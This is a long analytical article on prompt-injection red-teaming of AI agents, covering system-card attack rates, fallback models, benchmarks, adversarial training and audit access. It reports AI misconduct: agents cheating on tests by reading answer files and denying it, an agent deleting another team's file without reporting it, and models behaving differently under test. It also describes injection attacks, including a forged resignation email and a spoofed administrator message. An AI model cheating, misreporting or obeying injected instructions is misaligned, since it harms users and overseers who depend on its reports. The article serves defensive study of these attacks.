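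The 6,000 emails also provide less evidence than 6,000 independent trials would. People averaged three attempts each, so they had little chance to revise an attack, and many probably tried the same well-known tricks. Counting each person as one trial would raise the limit to about 0.15%. This figure holds only if the participants were as skilled as the attackers the company is worried about, and a single exceptional entrant can change the outcome, as Gray Swan's 2026 contest showed.

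All the attempts also targeted one assistant with one set of instructions, so the challenge is a sample of one for email assistants in general. If a fifth of similar assistants had a serious weakness, a test of a single assistant would have a four in five chance of missing it, however many emails people sent.

The result is still good evidence about opportunistic attackers. People made thousands of attempts against a model that was several months old and protected by a short list of rules, and all of them failed. Willison, who has long been sceptical of claims to have fixed prompt injection, takes this as a sign that developers' training is making these attacks much harder. He would still not deploy a system in which a successful injection could do irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attacker might get through.

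### Which model answered?

A published attack success rate may not describe the model named beside it. Fable 5.1 has classifiers that block certain requests related to hacking or biology and pass them to an older model to answer. From September, Anthropic included these fallbacks in its injection tests because users encounter them.

In the coding tests against the older Shade attacker, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests sent to Fable 5.1 that got a valid response. Attacks succeeded in 9.77% of the cases that Opus 4.8 handled and in none of the 369 that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The published rate of 9.26% is therefore almost entirely a measurement of Opus 4.8.

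Fallback probably also explains why the attack success rate for Opus 5 in coding rose from 0.56% in July to 2.68% in September. In the September test, Opus 4.8 answered 57% of the requests sent to Opus 5. Sonnet 5, which had no fallbacks, had almost the same rate in both months (0.31% and 0.3%), so there is no sign that the attacker had improved.

With the stronger attacker, Opus 4.8 handled about 64% of Fable 5.1's requests, and all the successful attacks were among them. No attack succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered directly. The zero-failure formula would put the upper limit on its attack success rate at about 0.1%, which would make Fable 5.1 extremely resistant to an attacker that nearly always succeeded against Opus 5.

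But the classifier had already removed the requests that looked most like hacking, so the remaining 2,826 were not a random sample. The removed requests may have included the most effective attacks, and the result doesn't show whether Fable 5.1 would have resisted those as well or failed on many of them. For a company that uses the product as sold, the combined rate of 56.87% is the relevant one for this test, because a fallback model can forward a tax document just as easily as the model the company thought it was using.

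Fallback does not always raise the attack success rate. On Gray Swan's benchmark of recorded attacks, attacks succeeded once in 1,653 runs against Opus 4.8 and four times in 5,471 runs against Fable 5.1, so the rates were nearly equal. The two models differed only when the attacker was stronger or the attack surface was different. In the browser test, fallback models answered in about 16% of attempts but accounted for 21 of the 29 successful attacks.

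Outside testers had the same difficulty with the previous version. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Claude Fable 5 because it refused some of their test prompts or routed them to Opus 4.8. A tester who didn't notice the switch would have attributed Opus 4.8's results to Fable 5.

Simple mistakes in the setup can matter as much. Gray Swan discovered that runs labelled "without thinking" in earlier cards had let the Claude 5 models reason, because a default setting had changed. In July, Anthropic reported an attack success rate of 0.39% in computer use for Opus 5, supposedly without reasoning. The corrected September figure was 3.57%, and the number of scenarios broken rose from one to four. The September test also included fallbacks, so the mistake may not account for the whole increase.

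### Why comparisons between companies are uneven

Anthropic publishes more detail than OpenAI about injection attacks on its models. Its recent system cards break down results by surface, by attempt and scenario, and by whether safeguards were on. VentureBeat reports that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.2 includes scores on injection benchmarks but not attack success rates for each surface. It also reports that the GPT-5.5 card, published in April 2026, has a single section on known attacks against connectors, which link the model to services such as email. OpenAI gives that result as a robustness score, where higher is better.

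Subtracting such a score from 100% doesn't give a figure directly comparable with Anthropic's rates. A score based on known attacks doesn't measure how often an attacker who revises each attempt would succeed, and the two companies used different scenarios. Automated attackers such as Shade, OpenAI's GPT-Red and Google DeepMind's teams of agents also differ in skill, what they can see and how many tries they get.

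More disclosure can also make a company look worse. Anthropic's 31.5% figure produced an alarming headline, but a company that tested only known attacks on one surface would have had no comparable figure to report, so the lack of an alarming figure is not evidence of safety.

Gray Swan's benchmark avoids some of these problems by running the same recorded attacks against models from several companies. On the September version, the attack success rates within 15 attempts were 1.0% for Fable 5.1, 4.8% for Opus 5 and 6.5% for Fable 5. The lowest rate for a model from another company was 9.2%, for Gemini 3.7 Flash, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%.

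Anthropic notes that the other companies' models, as in July's test, ran on public services that may have included extra safeguards. Gray Swan tested the Claude models with the ordinary blocking classifiers but without Anthropic's special protections against injection. Suppose 40% of attackers would succeed against a rival's model alone, and a hidden filter stops half of them. The benchmark would show 20%. That is the right figure for a company that buys the same filtered service, but it is half the true rate for a company that runs the model through another supplier without the filter.

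Hidden safeguards can't explain Claude's lead, but they make it impossible to tell how much of a rival's score comes from the model and how much from the safeguards. The benchmark also leaves out protections that Anthropic's own products include, so it doesn't compare finished products. A company building its own agent needs to check which of those protections it would get.

The choice of attacks also makes the comparison uneven. Attackers in a contest tailor their attacks to the models they are given, so those models tend to do worse on a benchmark built from the results. For this reason, Anthropic warned in July that Gemini 3.1 Pro's score was not directly comparable with the others, and in September it stopped reporting scores for models that the contests had targeted. Gray Swan also did not test Qwen 3.8 on computer use, where Fable 5.1 did worst, so Qwen's average covers a different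 set of tasks.

Even one model's scores are hard to compare over time. Opus 5's attack success rate within 15 attempts was 2.0% in July and 4.8% in September. Between the two tests, the benchmark gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks, and the later test included fallbacks. On the September version, Fable 5.1's rate was 1.0%, almost four-fifths lower than Opus 5's. Comparing it with Opus 5's July rate instead would make the reduction look like only half.

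The benchmark is also a fixed list of attacks, so a good result on it may not carry over to others. Gemini 3.7 Flash was the best non-Claude model, yet Google DeepMind's attacking agents broke it in 94 of 100 scenarios. In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on an external Gray Swan benchmark. In Anthropic's own browser test a month later, run without safeguards, 29.7% of attempts against Mythos 5 succeeded.

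### How much has really improved?

There is strong evidence of real progress. In browser tests with 129 scenarios and no safeguards, attacks succeeded 31.5% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 3.70% of the time against Opus 5, two months later. The number of scenarios broken fell from 81 to 11. With safeguards, no attacks on Opus 5 succeeded. Gray Swan, an outside company, also found improvements on its own benchmark, and thousands of attack emails from strangers failed against an older model. The Decoder had reason to write that Opus 5 "may have solved" injection in browsers.

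These tests also gave attackers advantages that many real attackers lack. Sending a stranger's assistant a single email containing a published prompt injection used to work fairly reliably, but it now has very little chance of success if the assistant runs on one of the most resistant models with good safeguards.

The technique still works for some attackers. In the coding results, published five weeks after the browser result of zero, the stronger attacker succeeded at least once in each of the 40 scenarios against Opus 5, even with the detector on. Its average success rate was 18%, so many scenarios would have needed only a few attempts. Auto mode's second layer, which monitors tool calls, might have stopped many of the remaining attacks, but Anthropic did not report how it would have done in that test. We can't infer this from the browser result, which involved different attacks on a different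 surface.

The figures also go out of date quickly. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), so even the September results describe a model that has since been replaced. Attackers improve on a similar timescale.

Even a very low attack success rate can matter at scale. Anthropic points out that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes. If each assistant has a 0.1% chance of obeying it, the expected number of thefts is one, and at 0.5% it is five. These averages hold whether or not the assistants fail independently, but independence affects how widely the outcomes vary. Assistants that share a model and similar instructions will tend to fail together, so most mailings might achieve nothing while an occasional one succeeds against hundreds of people.

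## Does red-teaming make an agent safer, or only measure it?

Red-teaming by itself only measures how easily an attacker can hijack an agent. The agent becomes safer if someone uses the successful attacks to retrain the model or fix the safeguards around it. Finding more attacks doesn't guarantee a safer agent. In a November 2026 study, an agent retrained on the larger of two collections of attacks was usually easier to hijack than one retrained on the smaller, possibly because the larger collection repeated a few tricks in different words.

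### One round of repairs at OpenAI

In the repair cycle, developers find an attack that works, train the agent to resist it, adjust the surrounding safeguards and attack again. OpenAI's December 2025 post describes one round of this cycle for its browser agent, ChatGPT Atlas.

OpenAI trained the attacker, a language model, by reinforcement learning because a harmful task can take the agent dozens of steps, and the attacker gets no signal of success or failure until the end. When the attacker tested drafts on the simulator, it also saw the agent's private reasoning. That reasoning might show, for example, that the agent had noticed an instruction but distrusted its source, which would indicate what to change. OpenAI calls this access an "asymmetric advantage" over outside attackers.

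In one attack, an email told the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the letter. OpenAI also reports that its attacker found strategies that had not appeared in its human red-teaming or outside reports.

OpenAI then trained a new version of the agent, giving priority to attacks that still worked, and released it to all Atlas users. It also strengthened the safeguards outside the model. According to Tech Digest's *OpenAI warns prompt injection attacks remain persistent risk for AI browsers*, the updated safeguards detected and blocked the resignation attack.

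OpenAI's update fixed one known attack, but the company gave no attack success rate from before or after it. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says AI browsers may always be vulnerable to prompt injection attacks* reports that a spokesperson declined to say whether successful injections had measurably fallen. Readers therefore couldn't tell whether the agent had become more resistant to attacks in general or only to those in its training.

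### Training the attacker and the defender together

OpenAI published more evidence in July 2026, when it described GPT-Red, a stronger attacker. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026, *GPT-Red*) trained it alongside a group of defending models. The attacker earns a reward for a successful attack that keeps to the rules, and a defender for resisting the attack and finishing its original task. As the defenders learn to resist one technique, the attacker has to find another.

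In a smaller experiment on direct injections, defenders trained this way resisted attacks better on separate tests than defenders trained against a fixed attacker. This is good evidence that red-teaming can improve a model, at least against that type of attack.

Here too, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks when Wallace and colleagues used a single defender. They fixed this by adding many defenders with different strengths, so the attacker had to look for each one's weakness.

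OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) reports that its automated attacker broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios copied from Gray Swan's Arena contest, compared with 13% for human attackers. OpenAI then used the automated attacks to train GPT-5.6. Attacks that imitate the model's own reasoning succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1, but less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol.

That is a large improvement, but against a technique OpenAI already knew about. To see how the model handled less familiar attacks, Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and tested it on the stronger half. They also withheld some datasets and all coding-agent tasks from training. By the end of training, the model resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks, depending on the test. Some of the recorded successes may have been grading errors, but many attacks still succeeded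 in the tests where the model did worst.

After the researchers corrected a grading error, the results showed that GPT-5.6 had also resisted every recorded human attack from the Arena. But GPT-5.6 Sol did worse on the transferable attacks from Gray Swan's follow-up round, with an attack success rate of 20% within 15 attempts, though these attacks were probably harder. A perfect score on one set of withheld attacks therefore doesn't guarantee a good score on the next.

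### A larger collection and a weaker agent

*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared two automated attackers, PISmith and RL-Hammer, by how well their attacks worked as training material. Both were run against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 560 simulated tasks. PISmith succeeded at least once on 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 successful attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and collected 4,282.

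The researchers then retrained separate copies of the model on the two collections. They tested each copy on 40 cases from AgentDojo, a different benchmark, using one fixed attack and two automated searches that could make about 250 attempts per case. The most successful attack against the copy trained on PISmith's attacks worked in 19 of the 40 cases, and the most successful against the copy trained on RL-Hammer's worked in 11.

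They repeated the comparison with a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, and a second training method. In reinforcement learning, the model tries each task itself and earns a reward if it finishes the user's task without obeying the attacker. In imitation training, it learns to copy its own actions from runs without an attack. The table shows the number of cases, out of 40, that the most successful attack broke. Its last column covers the attacks found by PIPETTE, the researchers' own system.

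| Model and training method | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, imitation | 6 | 8 | 2 |

PISmith's collection produced the weaker agent in three of the four comparisons, but two of those differences are only one or two cases. Even the gap between 19 and 11 could be luck, since a gap at least that large would appear about one time in ten if the two collections were equally good for training, treating the results as separate random samples. The study is therefore good evidence that a larger collection doesn't reliably make an agent safer, but it only weakly supports the claim that PISmith's attacks are worse for training.

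The 40 cases were also unusually hard, because He et al. chose ones in which fixed attacks had already succeeded on the unprotected Qwen3-4B. The result of 19 out of 40 is therefore not an estimate of how often attacks would succeed on ordinary tasks.

### Many wordings of a few techniques

He and colleagues attribute the result partly to how the attackers learn. PISmith and RL-Hammer both generate a group of attacks on the same task, then compare each result with the average for the group:

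credit = (result − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

The result is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. If one attack in a group of 16 succeeds, it gets a credit of about 3.9, and each failure gets about −0.26. Training makes attacks with positive credit more likely. The credit doesn't depend on whether an attack resembles earlier ones, so reusing a trick on another task gets as much credit as inventing a new one.

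Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026) noticed in *PISmith* that an attacker trained this way can become repetitive before it finds anything that works well. Their tool encourages more varied word choices while successes are rare, and gives those successes up to five times the usual weight. It reduces both adjustments as the success rate rises. He and colleagues suspect that this reduction makes PISmith stop exploring once it has found a trick that works.

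RL-Hammer can reward attacks for differing in text from other attacks. But its developers found that it could earn this reward by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text. An agent trained on these attacks might see thousands of different messages that all claim, for example, that the user's task is already finished. It could learn to resist that claim and remain vulnerable to other attacks.

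To check this explanation, He and colleagues had a language model describe how each successful attack redirected the agent, leaving out details such as account numbers. Software reduced these descriptions to 32 recurring techniques, and another language model rated from 0 to 1 how well those techniques explained attacks from a separate collection. If an attacker keeps finding new techniques, the rating should rise during training. The rating levelled off at about 0.20 for RL-Hammer on Qwen3-4B and stopped improving early for PISmith. It reached about 0.60 for PIPETTE.

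This supports the explanation but does not prove it. Nobody has checked the language model's ratings against human judgements, and the collections also differed in size and in how the tools sampled attacks. He and colleagues accept that a lack of variety may not be the only cause.

### A reward for new techniques

PIPETTE gives its attacker an additional reward for novelty:

novelty reward = success × (1 − how well known techniques explain the attack)

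A successful attack that known techniques explain completely earns no novelty reward, while one with an explanation score of 0.25 earns 0.75. Failed attacks earn nothing, so the attacker can't collect the reward by writing nonsense. PIPETTE updates its list of known techniques every 25 training steps, so a new technique stops earning much once it is added.

Agents trained on PIPETTE's attacks did best in all four comparisons. The greater variety of those attacks may not explain the whole improvement, because PIPETTE also broke slightly more of the practice tasks than PISmith did (70.54%) and collected more attacks (8,299). But it collected only about 16% more, and the agents trained on its attacks were broken in fewer than half as many cases as those trained on PISmith's.

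### Resisting an attack without abandoning the task

An agent can also achieve a low attack success rate by abandoning its task. Suppose the email assistant stops whenever a message looks suspicious. The attacker's email can't make it forward the tax document, so it gets a perfect score on a security test. But the user doesn't get a summary, and any stranger can disable the assistant by sending one suspicious message. If the assistant also stops at harmless messages that contain instructions, it fails users who aren't under attack.

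Training an agent to resist attacks can make it complete fewer harmless tasks. Llama-3.1-8B completed 39 of AgentDojo's 97 harmless tasks before training, but only 15 after imitation training on RL-Hammer's attacks and 16 after imitation training on PISmith's. In both cases, imitation training made the model harder to hijack than reinforcement learning did, so a company that looked only at attack success rates would have chosen imitation training.

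Reinforcement learning preserved more of the agent's usefulness, but it still has a weakness. An agent that obeys the attacker and an agent that stops too early both earn zero for the whole task, although they need different corrections. PIPETTE adds two kinds of guidance:

- The agent learns to make two checks before each action. It looks for instructions in the latest tool output, then checks that each tool call it plans serves a goal the user authorised.
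- The developer scores each token of the agent's output by comparing how likely the model would be to write it under two hidden prompts. One tells the model to ignore the injection, and the other tells it to obey.

The token score is log(probability when told to ignore the injection ÷ probability when told to obey it). A token with a probability of 0.6 under the first prompt and 0.2 under the second scores log 3, or about 1.1, so training makes it more likely. Training makes tokens with negative scores less likely. The developer can compute these scores only because it knows during training which text is the injection, whereas the finished agent has to find the injection itself.

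He and colleagues tested each addition on Qwen3-4B, using a fixed attack that imitates the formatting of a conversation:

| Training | Attacks that succeeded | User tasks finished under attack | Harmless tasks finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.2% | 31.9% | 61.9% |
| Reward for the final outcome only | 3.6% | 45.5% | 59.8% |
| With the two checks added | 2.4% | 56.9% | 60.8% |
| With token scores added as well | 1.4% | 58.1% | 65.0% |

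Ordinary reinforcement learning on PIPETTE's attacks provided most of the security. The additions to it mainly helped the agent finish the user's work. The PromptGuard detector held the same attack's success rate to 0.24%, but the agent finished only 16% of the user's tasks because the detector discards the whole tool output when it raises an alarm.

### Results against fixed and persistent attackers

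He and colleagues trained four models with PIPETTE. Across five fixed attacks on AgentDojo, the average attack success rate was below 0.5% for three of the trained models. For the fourth, GPT-OSS-20B, it fell from 47.3% to 2.2%. Persistent attackers succeeded more often. The table shows the share of the 40 hard cases that the stronger of the two automated searches broke, with up to 248 attempts per case.

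| Model | Before PIPETTE | After PIPETTE |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.5% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 70.0% | 5.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 92.5% | 10.0% |

The search used a small attacker model with 4 billion parameters and no instructions about PIPETTE. It broke Meta-SecAlign, another trained defence, in only 12.5% of cases, whereas Nasr and colleagues' stronger version of the search succeeded in 96% of their scenarios. The target models and scenarios differed, but a stronger attacker would probably break PIPETTE more often too. A larger search might also do so, as He and colleagues acknowledge.

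PIPETTE had little effect on ordinary work. Of the 97 harmless tasks, Qwen3-4B finished three more than before and Llama-3.1-8B one more, while the other two models each finished one fewer. The checks changed Qwen3-4B's average running time per task by less than two-thirds of a second.

Training reduced task completion more under persistent attack. During the stronger search, Qwen3.6-27B finished 97.5% of the user's tasks before training and 90% afterwards. When trained with SecOPD, a rival method, it finished 92.5%, but 30% of attacks succeeded.

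An agent can complete both the user's task and the attacker's in the same run, so the most useful measure is how often it completes only the user's. Based on the published rates, the share of runs in which this happened was between 62.5% (92.5% − 30%) and 70% with SecOPD, and between 85% and 90% with PIPETTE. A developer could report this share directly, which would prevent an agent from scoring well by abandoning its work.

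### Counting techniques and withholding attacks

Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, suggests that when a vendor says it trained an agent on thousands of successful attacks, people should ask how many were really the same attack. A developer can answer by grouping the attacks by how they redirect the agent and reporting the number of groups alongside the total. A language model can do the first sorting, but people should check a sample, since the model may split one technique into several groups or merge different ones.

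A developer can test whether an agent resists unfamiliar attacks by withholding from training every attack that uses a particular technique. Withholding a random sample is not enough. Suppose a collection of 7,000 attacks uses five techniques. If the developer withholds 700 at random, the agent will almost certainly see all five techniques in training, and a good score on the withheld attacks may show only that it recognises those techniques in new wording.

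It also helps to take some test attacks from a different source than the training attacks. GPT-Red produced both the training attacks and many of OpenAI's withheld attacks, so both sets could have missed the same techniques. The human attacks from Gray Swan were a more independent check.

A company that rents its model can keep a private collection of attacks and run them, along with a set of harmless tasks, before and after each update. It can then use the results to repair its own safeguards. For example, GPT-Red sent an AI-run vending machine at OpenAI's office a message with false details that made it appear to come from an administrator, and the machine cut an expensive item's price to $0.50. Software that verified the sender before allowing a price change would block that attack however the message was worded.

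After each repair, testers need to search for attacks again, because replaying the old ones can't reveal new weaknesses. He et al. ran PIPETTE's attacker only against the original models and left further rounds for later work, noting that a single round cannot reveal weaknesses that appear only after retraining.

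## What can testing from outside reveal, and what does it miss?

Testing from outside can prove that an agent has a weakness, but not that it has none. It also lets testers compare agents on the same test. But outside testers usually can't tell which part of a system stopped an attack, and sometimes can't even tell which model they tested. Documents and logs would fill many of these gaps for deployed agents, often better than access to the model's weights would.

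### Levels of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several levels of access an auditor might have. With black-box access, the auditor can send messages to the email assistant and see what it does. Grey-box access adds limited information from inside the model, such as the probability it gave to each possible next token. With white-box access, the auditor can read the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), record its internal activity and train it further.

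Outside-the-box access gives an auditor information about the system, such as its source code, training data, deployment settings and the developer's own test results. An auditor can have it alongside any of the other levels, or without being able to run the system at all. The table follows Casper and colleagues' classification. Its grey-box column is for an auditor who sees only output probabilities from inside the model.

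| Test | Black-box | Grey-box | White-box | Outside-the-box only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run a fixed set of test inputs | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Write attacks by hand | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Try attacks developed on another model | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Search for attacks using only the outputs | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Search using output probabilities | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Calculate from the weights which changes of wording would help an attack | No | No | Yes | No |
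| Alter or study the model's internal activity | No | No | Yes | No |
| Retrain the model to look for hidden abilities | No | No | Yes | No |
| Review training data, methods and source code | No | No | No | Yes |
| Aim new tests at gaps in the developer's own | No | No | No | Yes |

Casper and colleagues also describe "de facto" white-box access, in which the auditor runs computations on the model through the developer's servers but can't copy the weights. This access permits every white-box test in the table. They want audit reports to state what access the auditors had, because readers can't interpret the results without knowing it.

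### The case against relying on black-box access

When Casper and colleagues wrote, outside audits of the leading proprietary models had mostly been black-box. Their main objection to such audits is that an AI system accepts too many possible inputs for anyone to try them all. Auditors have to guess which inputs matter, so the results depend partly on their guesses. Without further assumptions about the system, testing a finite number of inputs cannot guarantee how it will respond to the rest.

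A developer who knows the test can also change the system's answers to the test questions without fixing the underlying flaw. Auditors can't rely on a model's explanation of why it did something, since the explanation may not match how it reached the decision. A model may not even accurately report what it did. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that all five models the UK's AI Security Institute tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated, and most did not admit it when asked.

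Casper and colleagues argue that white-box access can provide evidence that a failure is absent, which querying alone does poorly. Their example is a model that might tailor its answers to a user's politics. A black-box auditor can only collect conversations in which the model didn't do this, while a white-box auditor can train a classifier to predict the user's politics from the model's internal activity. If the classifier fails, the model probably has no such information to act on. This is stronger evidence than a set of harmless conversations, but a better classifier might still succeed, and Casper and colleagues accept that these methods are imperfect.

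White-box access also helps with repairs. An auditor who sees only the inputs and outputs can give the developer examples of failures to train on, but that training may not fix the cause. If the auditor can trace a failure to a particular part of the model, the developer has something more specific to change.

### The case for black-box access as a minimum

Cen and Alur (2024) argue in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that every meaningful audit needs black-box access, though it is not always enough. They argue that access to the training data, the training procedure or the model's "skeleton" (its design without the learned weights) cannot replace it, because two models that share any of these can still behave differently. For example, a training document may show that the developer taught the email assistant to ignore commands in messages, but an auditor has to test the assistant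 to find out whether it does.

Black-box testing has been compared to crash-testing a car. The tester doesn't need the blueprints, and the same crash test works on every make. An auditor can likewise reuse a test after a developer redesigns its model, run it before release, and cover situations that have not yet come up in use. The developer also has to reveal few trade secrets.

Cen and Alur draw on statistics to advise how much further access to demand. An auditor starts with a presumption and asks whether the evidence is strong enough to overturn it. Suppose a rule allows an email assistant to obey at most 2% of a defined set of hostile messages, and the auditor samples that set at random.

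- **If the auditor presumes compliance,** six successful attacks in 100 would be good evidence of a breach, because an assistant that met the limit would produce six or more less than 2% of the time. No successes in 20 attempts would leave the presumption standing, although an assistant that obeyed 10% of the messages would get that result about one time in eight.
- **If the auditor presumes a breach,** the company has to overturn the presumption. It would need 149 failed attacks in a row for the chance of so clean a result, at a true rate of 2%, to fall below 5%.

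The first presumption gives the company a reason to share as little as possible, and the second gives it a reason to help the auditor collect evidence. Cen and Alur found that a New York City law requiring "statistically significant" bias audits of hiring software does not specify which presumption to use. The requirement is therefore unclear, because a test can give statistically significant evidence against a presumption but never in favour of it.

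The calculation also needs a defined set of messages to sample from, which doesn't exist when an attacker keeps inventing new ones. Compliance is even harder to verify when the rule is that no email may ever make the assistant forward a tax document, because testers may find an email that makes it break the rule but can't show from any sample that no such email exists.

The two papers are compatible, since a test can be necessary without being sufficient. They differ mainly over how much more access auditors should ask for. Cen and Alur think full access to the process that produced the model is often unnecessary, because an audit meant for many systems can't be tailored to the details of each one. Casper and colleagues want white-box and outside-the-box access wherever the stakes call for closer scrutiny.

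Black-box results may not match how a system behaves in practice if the tested system differs from the one people use, so Cen and Alur go too far in treating the match as guaranteed. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Models do not always mention this recognition in their reasoning, so Anthropic looks for signs of it in their internal activity, which a black-box tester cannot examine.

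### What has changed since 2024

Later work has weakened one of Casper and colleagues' arguments. They expected white-box attacks to be stronger, mainly because attacks calculated from a model's internals work very well on image classifiers, though they acknowledged that text is harder to attack this way. Nasr and colleagues found such attacks unreliable on language models and had most of their success without using the weights. Some extra information still helps, such as the target's private reasoning, which OpenAI lets its attacker see.

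The argument that internal access helps explain failures has held up better. Ye and colleagues needed access to the models' internal activity to show that models confuse who is speaking, whereas a black-box test would have shown only that some injections work. Anthropic's internal analyses of Claude Mythos 5 suggest that when the model takes reckless actions in pursuit of a user's goal, it represents them as crossing a line. This affects which fix to choose, because clearer instructions would help a model that misunderstood its limits more than one that understood and ignored them.

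AI products have also become more complicated. A product in 2026 may combine several models and filters under one name, so knowing one model's weights is less useful for predicting what customers will experience.

### What outside tests can establish

One successful attack proves that a weakness exists. If a hostile email makes an assistant forward a tax document, the developer can't dismiss the finding on the grounds that the tester never saw the model's weights. If the tester records the email, the settings and how often the attack works, the developer can repeat the attack and check whether a fix helps.

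Outside tests are also good for comparing systems. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched on 1 December 2026, publishes results from 17 safety benchmarks. One of them measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with whatever scores their work. Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 scenarios and averaged the share of runs in which each one cheated. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one agent that had to free up space in a file store shared by several teams. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using, and finished without filing a report.

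Cheating rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. Even with an interval that wide, the result supports preferring Opus 5.5 to Gemini 3.8 Flash, but it would be a poor basis for choosing between Opus 5.5 and a model that scored 6%.

The ranking also applies only to cheating. Faisal reports that Google's newest Gemini models were among the strongest on the tracker's test of indirect prompt injection, although they cheated more often than the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The injection results matter more when choosing a model for an email assistant.

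Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data. This makes the scores harder to game, but also makes it harder for other researchers to judge whether each scenario is fair. The company pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, though it also sells private tests to AI developers. Even so, a common test run by someone other than the developers is an improvement, because most public safety data comes from the developers themselves.

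Testers who control the test environment can learn more than whether the agent passed. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity challenges. Under ordinary instructions, the average pass rate was 41.5%, but an audit of 1,518 records of the agents' actions showed that the models had solved only 26.1% without cheating. Some had searched the internet for published solutions, and others had read the answers from the test system's files.

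Outside testers can also change one thing at a time and measure the effect, without access to the model's weights. In the same study, the strictest warning against cheating cut the overall cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more when warned.

### Which component stopped the attack?

Suppose a tester sends the same 100 hostile emails to two assistants, and neither forwards the tax document. In the first, the model reads every message and ignores the instructions. In the second, an injection detector removes all 100 messages, but the model would have obeyed 60 of them. The assistants get the same score, but an attacker who finds wording that the detector misses has a good chance of success against the second assistant.

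An auditor who controls the deployment can run the emails again with the detector off, then with the monitor off. In Anthropic's coding tests of Claude Opus 5, the detector provided most of the protection against the stronger attacker, but someone who could test only the protected version would not have known that.

A company that builds an assistant around a rented model can already switch off its own detector and monitor to see what each one blocks. It can't switch off the filters that the model's provider runs, so it depends on the provider for information about what they block. A log of which component blocked each message would often be enough, and the provider could supply it without exposing any weights.

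Publishing these details could help attackers. Nasr and colleagues' automated attacker did better against MELON once it had a description of the defence. That is a good reason to share the details with auditors in confidence instead of publishing them. But it does little to justify withholding them from auditors, since determined attackers can learn a lot about a defence by trial and error.

Developers hide some components on purpose. Anthropic's original system card for Claude Fable 5, quoted by Willison (2026), described a safeguard that would make the model less effective on requests about developing the most advanced language models, without telling the user or switching to another model. A tester who had not read the card could have mistaken this for an ordinary limit on the model's ability. Willison recounts that Anthropic apologised after an outcry and replaced the safeguard with a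 visible switch to Claude Opus 4.8. People learned about the original safeguard from a document, which is a small example of what outside-the-box access can add.

### Which model answered?

Fable 5 has the same weights as the restricted Claude Mythos 5 but different safeguards, including the classifiers that divert certain requests. What happens to a flagged request depends on how the customer uses the model. At launch, Anthropic's apps passed it to an Opus model and told the user. Through the API, the request failed with a stated reason unless the developer had turned on a fallback. Some other Anthropic products switched models automatically, and customers couldn't change that.

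Testers could easily miss a switch from Fable 5 to its fallback model, Opus 4.8. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, recorded the switch in a separate log entry and not in the answer. The testing company Vals AI published two scores for Fable 5 on a set of graduate-level science questions. Fable 5 ranked second, with 93.18%, when Opus 4.8 answered the questions it refused, and 94th, with 55.56%, when refusals counted as failures. The scores reflect what a customer gets with and without the fallback, but neither measures how well Fable 5 itself knows science.

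This also matters for prompt injection. According to an Anthropic help page, the checks review everything the model reads, including web search results, files and content from connected services. Text in a stranger's email can therefore change which model handles the user's mail. A tester who uses only ordinary messages may miss the model that some hostile messages would reach.

Settings can also differ between customers. Anthropic lets users of Claude Opus 5 turn off automatic switching. If they do, a flagged request pauses the conversation. Two companies that say they use Opus 5 may therefore be running systems that respond differently to the same email.

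Labelling each response with the model that produced it would solve most of this problem, and Anthropic's API does so when it falls back to another model. The label reveals very little that the developer would want to keep secret. It does show attackers when a classifier has reacted, but customers need the same information to know which model they tested.

### Content and routes that nobody tested

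Testers can attack only through the sources they know about. A red team that plants hostile emails may never learn that the assistant also reads calendar entries, shared files or notes saved from earlier conversations. If an assistant reads from six sources and can take five kinds of action, there are 30 combinations in which content from a source might trigger an unwanted action. A tester who knows about only two of the sources can cover at most ten.

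Tools such as PI-Hunter can find some of the missing sources by varying the user's requests, but a list of the agent's tools and permissions is quicker and more complete. The company that deployed the agent usually has this list, so an auditor doesn't need the model developer's cooperation. The list may reveal how the company works and where it keeps sensitive data, so the company would want the auditor to keep the list confidential.

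A test can cover many scenarios and still miss an attack that works. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a commissioned test of Claude Code in which no attack succeeded in 72 scenarios, each run ten times. An independent researcher then tried a different route of attack and succeeded in roughly 60% to 80% of a small number of attempts.

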